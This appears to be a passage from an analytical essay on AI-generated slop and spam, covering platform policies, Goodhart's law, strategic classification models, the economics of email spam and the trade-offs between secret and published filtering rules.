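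The music service Deezer has better figures on how spam makes money than any site that publishes writing. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), it reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. It labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, usually because bots played the tracks to collect royalties. At that rate, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

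Leaving a track out of recommendations doesn't stop this fraud, since a bot doesn't need a recommendation to find a track. Refusing to pay for fake plays removes the reward, and it also works against people who use bots to play human-made music. The uploads keep coming, presumably because uploaders can send the same track to many services at once and need only one of them to pay. Any website that removes the rewards for slop has the same problem if spammers can post the same text elsewhere.

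Deezer's recommendation rule also applies to every fully AI-generated track, however good it is. The loss is probably small because these tracks have so few genuine listeners. A text forum would need its own figures before copying the rule, because many people read AI-written posts.

### Sites that earn from volume

arXiv and curl gain nothing from a flood of submissions. A social network sells advertising next to whatever people look at, so slop that holds their attention earns money for the network as well as for the person who posted it. Some networks also provide the tools for making it.

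LinkedIn added several AI writing features, including a prominent button to "enhance" posts and messages, according to Engadget. For a time, it encouraged members to let a model rewrite their posts while its editors trained a classifier to demote generic ones. In July 2026, when it added the button for reporting slop, it replaced the "enhance" button with a proofreader meant to preserve the author's voice. LinkedIn thus stopped encouraging AI rewrites, but this may not have reduced AI writing much, since members can still paste in text from any chatbot.

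At about the same time, Snapchat announced that Spotlight, its feed of public videos, would no longer recommend fully AI-generated videos. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the restriction doesn't apply to videos that people edited or enhanced with Snapchat's own AI tools, though these carry a label. Treating edited videos differently from generated ones may be reasonable, but a video's quality doesn't depend on whose software was used to edit it.

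Meta has gone furthest in the other direction. In July 2026 it launched an image generator, Muse Image, and previewed a video generator. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the two would "dramatically expand the universe of content" on its platforms. Meta's later penalty for unlabelled AI images is consistent with this, because the penalty is for omitting the label, not for using AI.

The companies' efforts against slop may still be sincere, since people leave when a feed gets bad enough and the advertising money goes with them. But a company can measure a post's views today, while it can rarely tell which posts made someone give up on the site a year later. A manager with a quarterly target will find it easier to justify showing the post.

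### Who bears the cost

Avasthi criticised arXiv's limit the day after it took effect, saying that those affected include a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work, a student posting the chapters of a thesis, and anyone with a conference deadline. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. The limit hardly affects a large group, whose members can share the submitting, but a lone author cannot do this.

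Fees are hardest on people with little money, and endorsement requirements are hardest on people with few contacts. Newcomers are more likely than established authors to lack both, and they have no record that could persuade a moderator to make an exception. The harm is hard to see because people who never get in don't appear in the site's figures, while established users who lose a privilege complain to people who know them.

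A site can reduce the burden by charging for volume instead of entry. In 2026, the AI conference IJCAI set a fee of $100 per paper but waived it for any paper whose authors appeared on no other submission, according to *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026). A beginner with one paper pays nothing, and a group that submits 20 pays for all of them. The rule suits a conference, where authors use their real names and have a reputation to lose. On an anonymous forum, a spammer with a hundred accounts would look like a hundred beginners and get a hundred free posts. The forum can therefore let newcomers post for free only if it can tell them from fake accounts or is willing to read the posts from both.

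At SocArXiv, a much smaller server for social science, people will go on judging papers without deferring to automated systems, according to its director, Philip Cohen. He writes that many independent researchers want to meet scholarly standards but need guidance, and he promises appeals but not perfect consistency. SocArXiv's volunteers can give papers this attention only while the number of submissions stays manageable. To ease the pressure on its moderators, the server turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 while it worked out a policy.

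## Why filters get gamed and whether the contest settles

People have found a way round nearly every filter described so far, from age limits on accounts to AI detectors. dang describes AI text and its readers as adapting to each other in a "fascinating arms race", and says "where it ends up is anyone's guess". Many people are less cautious and think the filter always loses. Their argument goes roughly like this:

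1. A site can't directly measure what it cares about, so its filter measures a proxy, something that usually goes along with it.
2. Getting past the filter is worth something to the person posting.
3. That person can learn what the filter measures.
4. Faking the proxy costs less than producing the real thing.
5. So people fake the proxy, and it no longer separates good posts from bad ones.

### Goodhart's law

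The conclusion is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The better-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, and gaming is only one of them. A forum could run into all four if it ranked answers by length because its longer answers had tended to be better. Some answers are long for reasons unrelated to quality (regressional). The pattern may hold between 50 and 500 words but reverse at 10,000 (extremal). Answers may be long because their authors know a lot, so padding an answer adds length but not knowledge (causal). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives much the same example of this causal problem for programs that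 score chatbots' answers. People may also pad their answers on purpose to rise in the ranking (adversarial). Only this last problem is gaming, so the ranking would promote some bad answers even if every author were honest.

How badly a measure fails depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the measure loses its value very slowly as selection gets stricter. If huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, errors dominate the top of the ranking, and stricter selection can make the result worse. In that case, by their rough estimate, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 with quality can safely pick out the top 14% of items, but picking out the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A few hundred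 bought votes on a worthless post are a huge error of this kind, and a front page is a very strict selection because it shows only a tiny share of submissions.

### Whether the premises hold

Most filters measure proxies for quality. A detector measures wording, and a vote count measures how many accounts pressed a button. But some rules come close to measuring quality directly. Wikipedia's G15, for example, targets invented references, which are themselves a defect. Someone who gets round the rule by citing real books slightly improves the article, although the books may not support what it says.

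Getting past a filter isn't always worth much. The curl project removed the reward for reporting invented security flaws by ending its bug bounty. The benefit of getting through also varies among people who break the same rule. Someone who posts a thousand advertisements a day will spend money to get through, while someone whose grammar checker left traces of AI in their writing may not know there is a filter.

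Learning what a filter measures is usually easy. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, point out that information about a classifier can leak and that outsiders can often work out its rule from its decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention a campaign in which people pooled their data to reconstruct the secret formula behind SCHUFA, a German credit score. People who want to disguise AI text don't have to understand the rule, because a model can follow it for them, as with the plugin built from Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing.

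The argument therefore depends mainly on whether faking is easier than doing the real thing. Hardt and colleagues give an example where it clearly is. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if schools used it to select pupils, parents could fill an attic with books nobody reads. With writing, this depends on the task. Prompting a model and disguising the result takes longer than typing a two-sentence comment. dang advises people who want readers to respect their articles to write them themselves, but writing a 2,000-word article takes hours, and faking it takes minutes.

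There is some evidence that simple proxies lose their value. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) sampled 3,000 computer science abstracts a month from arXiv for 2013 to 2025. In each of nine overlapping three-year periods, it identified the 100 words whose frequency had changed most unexpectedly and used a language model to sort them into style words and topic words. Far more style words rose and then fell between late 2022 and late 2025 than in any earlier period. Researchers may have started removing words that readers associate with AI, but newer models may also use those words less, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a list of telltale words from 2023 now catches less AI text than it used to.

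### A pass mark that everyone can see

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result. In the basic model by Hardt and colleagues, the site publishes a rule and each author then decides whether to change their text. An author whose text would fail looks for the cheapest change that would make it pass, and makes it only if

gain from passing > cost of the change

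The site knows this and tries to choose a rule that will still sort the original texts correctly after everyone has responded.

Suppose a site scores posts from 0 to 1 and sets its pass mark at 0.7, and that posts deserve to pass if they would score at least 0.7 without any faking. Passing is worth 1 unit of effort to every author, and raising a score by 0.1 takes half a unit. Authors will therefore raise their scores by up to 0.2 to pass, so every post with an original score above 0.5 passes. If the original scores are evenly distributed, half of the posts pass instead of 30%, and two in five of those that pass don't deserve to.

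The site can correct this by raising the mark to 0.9, which only authors above 0.7 can afford to reach.

| Original score | With a pass mark of 0.7 | With a pass mark of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.6 | Pays 0.50 and passes | Fails |
| 0.75 | Passes at no cost | Pays 0.75 and passes |
| 0.85 | Passes at no cost | Pays 0.25 and passes |
| 0.95 | Passes at no cost | Passes at no cost |

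The sorting is now right again, but honest authors between 0.7 and 0.9 bear a cost to pass that they didn't before. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the "social burden" as the average cost to people who deserve to pass. Here it rises from 0 to about 0.33. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, a site can't improve on the accuracy of its original mark without increasing this burden.

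The burden is also unequal. If changes cost one author 10 per unit instead of 5, perhaps because she is writing in her second language, she can raise her score by only 0.1. If her original score is 0.75, she deserves to pass but can't reach 0.9.

Raising the mark works only while faking is fairly costly. The site has to raise it by 1 divided by the cost per unit of faking, so in this example the required mark exceeds the top of the scale once that cost falls below about 3.3. At a cost of 1 per unit, anyone can reach any mark. A language model cuts the cost of grammar, polish and length to almost nothing, so demanding more of them won't solve the problem, and the site has to measure something that is still costly to fake.

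Hardt and colleagues tried this approach on data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a review. Removing a link to malware, for instance, defeats the purpose of posting the review. Their classifier took these costs into account, and it beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimated costs were partly wrong. The gaming was simulated, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have responded.

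### What a post has to earn

Whether mass-produced posts are worth making depends on a simple comparison. A post pays if

chance of passing the filter × value if it passes > cost of making and posting it

Suppose a post that passes the filter earns its author a dollar. If a person writes the posts and their time costs five dollars per post, the author loses money even without a filter. If a model writes each post for one cent, the author breaks even when 1% of posts pass. Even if a filter stopped 98% of posts, the author could spend $10,000 on a million of them and earn $20,000.

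An imperfect filter can still work, though, because the site can also make getting caught more expensive. If it bans the account whenever it catches a post, the poster has to buy a replacement, and new Reddit accounts were on sale for 9.3 cents in November.

| Situation | Share of posts the filter must stop to remove the profit |
|---|---|
| A person writes the post for $5 | None |
| A model writes the post for 1 cent | 99% |
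| A model writes it, and the site bans the account after every catch | About 91% |

A ban thus turns a spammer's profit under a 98% filter into a heavy loss. It also makes each false positive worse, since an honest person loses an account instead of a post.

Some uses of AI text are worth far more than the invented figure of a dollar per post. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) put the cost of a personalised scam email at about five cents, four for the model and one for the domain it was sent from. It estimated that a successful scam brings in $136, so the sender would break even with one success in about 2,700 emails.

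### What happened with email spam

Email brought a similar fall in costs long before AI could write. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) estimate that sending a million advertising letters would cost at least $250,000, while spammers would deliver a million emails for under $80.

What followed looked much like an arms race. Email providers blocked the addresses of computers that sent spam, so spammers sent it from botnets, which are large networks of other people's computers that they had taken over. Providers began to filter messages by content, so spammers wrote software that made every message slightly different. They also sent more spam to make up for what the filters stopped.

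Kanich and colleagues infiltrated one of these botnets and redirected some of its links to harmless copies of the advertised shops to count the customers. Over 26 days, 350 million emails for a pharmacy led to 28 sales worth $2,731.88, according to *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019). At $80 per million emails, delivery alone would have cost about $28,000, so the campaign presumably made sense only for someone who could send much more cheaply, such as the botnet's owner. But a later study by the same team estimated that each sales programme brought in $400,000 to $1 million a month.

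Email providers eventually relied more on who sent a message, using rules that don't require anyone to judge the text. Authentication checks that an email really comes from the domain it claims. This doesn't show that anybody wants the email, but it lets a provider track each domain's behaviour and make it harder for senders with bad records to reach people. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 75% after Google began to require some form of authentication. Since 2024, anyone who sends Gmail users more than 5,000 messages a day has also had to offer one-click unsubscription and keep their spam rate below 0.3%, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*.

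Kumaran says Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. At exactly 99.9%, about 15 million a day would still get through. The 99.9% figure is Google's own, can only reflect the spam Google knows about, and comes without a false positive rate. But most email users can confirm that they see little of the spam sent to them.

Spammers haven't given up, however, and spam made up 45% of the world's email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). The defence is also expensive. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes them as saying that the costs include lost messages and more than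 five times the server capacity that email would otherwise need. Filtering costs large providers less per message, which Rao and Reiley think helped to concentrate email in a few companies. Small forums may likewise come to depend on a few sellers of detectors.

Email providers still have to update their filters as spammers adapt, but the filters work well enough that people can use email without sorting through spam.

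### Why public posts are harder

An email spammer has to message each potential customer separately, and the pharmacy campaign sent over 12 million messages per sale. A public post can reach thousands of readers after passing the filter once. Each post that gets through is therefore worth more than an email that does, so the filter has to block a larger share of attempts to make spamming unprofitable.

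Most email spam also needs a link or a reply to make money, which gives filters something to look for. AI slop can earn advertising money just by holding people's attention, and on LinkedIn it may only have to make its author look busy.

When one big spammer was shut down in 2009, the world's email traffic fell by a third, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012). Gmail's rules for bulk senders also affect a limited number of organisations, but a threshold of 5,000 messages a day won't affect people who post slop only occasionally.

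Email users also agree much more about what spam is than readers do about slop. When an email filter wrongly flags a message, the recipient can often find it in a junk folder, but a reader can't look for a post that a site never showed.

Websites have an advantage over email providers because they issue their own accounts and can see everything those accounts do on the site, while Gmail has to accept mail from computers all over the internet. Many forums already use karma to give accounts a reputation similar to that of an email domain. The weakness of this approach is that people can easily create new accounts.

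### Secret rules and published ones

Hardt and colleagues argue that "secrecy is not a robust solution" to gaming, though they accept that some classifiers may need it. Keeping a filter's rule secret can even make the filter less accurate, because people respond to what they think the rule is.

Suppose the site in the earlier example sets its mark at 0.9, expecting everyone above 0.7 to reach it, but doesn't publish the mark. Authors guess it is 0.85. Those between 0.65 and 0.85 raise their scores to exactly 0.85 and fail. Those between 0.85 and 0.9 think they are safe, change nothing and also fail. Only authors who started at 0.9 or above pass, so the site rejects two thirds of the people who deserved to pass because authors guessed the mark 0.05 too low.

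Ghalme and colleagues call the extra errors caused by hiding a rule the "price of opacity", and show that a small error in people's guesses about the rule can cause many wrong decisions. The price can also be negative. If the site had kept its simple mark of 0.7 and authors had guessed 0.65, all the fakers would have stopped at 0.65 and failed, while everyone who deserved to pass would have passed. Secrecy can help a site that hasn't allowed for gaming, but only until the fakers learn to aim higher.

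*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers a site that keeps changing its rule. People see only the old rules and respond to a weighted average of them. In the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the site's mistakes by 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight people give each rule relative to the one after it. If γ is 0.9, the site makes ten times as many mistakes. A typical forum may do much better.

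Secret rules are also less fair. In an experiment with data on loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could disproportionately harm people with few social connections, because they can learn from fewer other people's results. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, make a similar point about insiders who know how a system works and outsiders who don't. On a forum, the outsiders are mostly newcomers, while a professional spammer can learn about the rules by running hundreds of test posts.

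A secret rule also makes appeals nearly useless, because authors can't show they complied with something they haven't seen. When people ask why users flagged their AI-written articles, dang sends them a list of comments from readers who object to such writing. The list explains the reaction but not what would have been acceptable.

Gmail combines the two approaches. It publishes its requirements for senders, and when it delays a message, it returns a code identifying the requirement the sender failed, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* lists only broad factors that the spam filter uses, such as the sender's domain and feedback from users.

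That division seems sensible for other sites too. Publishing a rule does little harm when following it is useful in itself or gives people something to lose. A spammer who authenticates a domain makes that domain easier to block. Publishing the phrases that raise a detector's score mostly helps people delete those phrases. A site can keep such a list secret and still have a moderator tell an author which passage was the problem.

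### Three possible outcomes

Filtering succeeds if faking costs more than it earns. This is most likely when the site judges the account's whole record as well as the text, when a lost account is expensive to replace, and when a post has to contain something that reveals its purpose, such as a link to the shop it advertises. The site also has to keep paying for the filter, as email providers do.

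The evader wins if disguise is easy, a single success is valuable and the site can't tolerate many false positives. Harsher penalties don't necessarily help, because they only affect people who get caught. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, authors choose how much of a task to give to AI and how much to disguise the result, and a detector can lead some of them to use AI more, however severe the penalty. For example, an author may avoid AI because she dislikes its stock phrases. If a detector flags the same phrases in her own writing, she has to edit them out whether or not she uses AI, so she no longer has a reason to avoid it.

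A detector can also make the writing worse. If a model produces better arguments than the author does, a detector may lead her to use it less and publish weaker arguments. If a detector flags polished writing as AI-generated, people add typing errors. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that some authors would respond in these ways, but not that most would. They also find that detection can't increase AI use if authors can't disguise it, or if the feature the detector penalises improves the writing, though detection can still lower quality in these cases.

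The third possibility is that people get past the filter by making the text better, which can happen with a rule against exaggeration. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models users who distort their views to follow a popular trend. A filter makes some of them tone down their posts just enough to pass, which brings the posts closer to what they really think. A stricter filter blocks more people, so the site has to weigh the benefit of reducing distortion against free expression.

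Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when a scoring rule can get people to make a real effort instead of cheating. In their example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. Studying raises both the test and homework marks, while each kind of cheating raises only one. A forum could similarly score answers on whether their sources support them and whether the person who asked says the answer worked. Suppose an hour of research adds 2 points to each score, and an hour of faking adds 3 points to only one. If the forum used a single score, faking would earn more. If it averaged the two, research would earn 2 points an hour and faking would earn 1.5.

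But if AI lets faking add 5 points an hour, faking earns 2.5 and research still earns 2. No other weighting would help, because at least one of the two scores must count for half or more. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that if people can get better scores by moving their effort from real work to faking, no reasonable rule based on those scores will stop them. If they can't, a simple weighted sum is enough to reward the real work.

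In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people near the pass mark are the most tempted to fake. They choose manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, over improvement, which is certain to work but takes more effort. People further from the mark improve only if the effort required is low enough.

Judging authors repeatedly makes improvement more attractive, because an author who has learned to write well can reuse the skill, while a faker has to pay for every post. According to *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), the long-run cost of improvement is its one-off cost multiplied by 1 − βγ, where β is how much the author cares about the future and γ is how much of the improvement lasts. If both are 0.9, an improvement with a one-off cost of $5 has a long-run cost of 95 cents. That can compete with faking at a dollar a post, but not at one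 cent.
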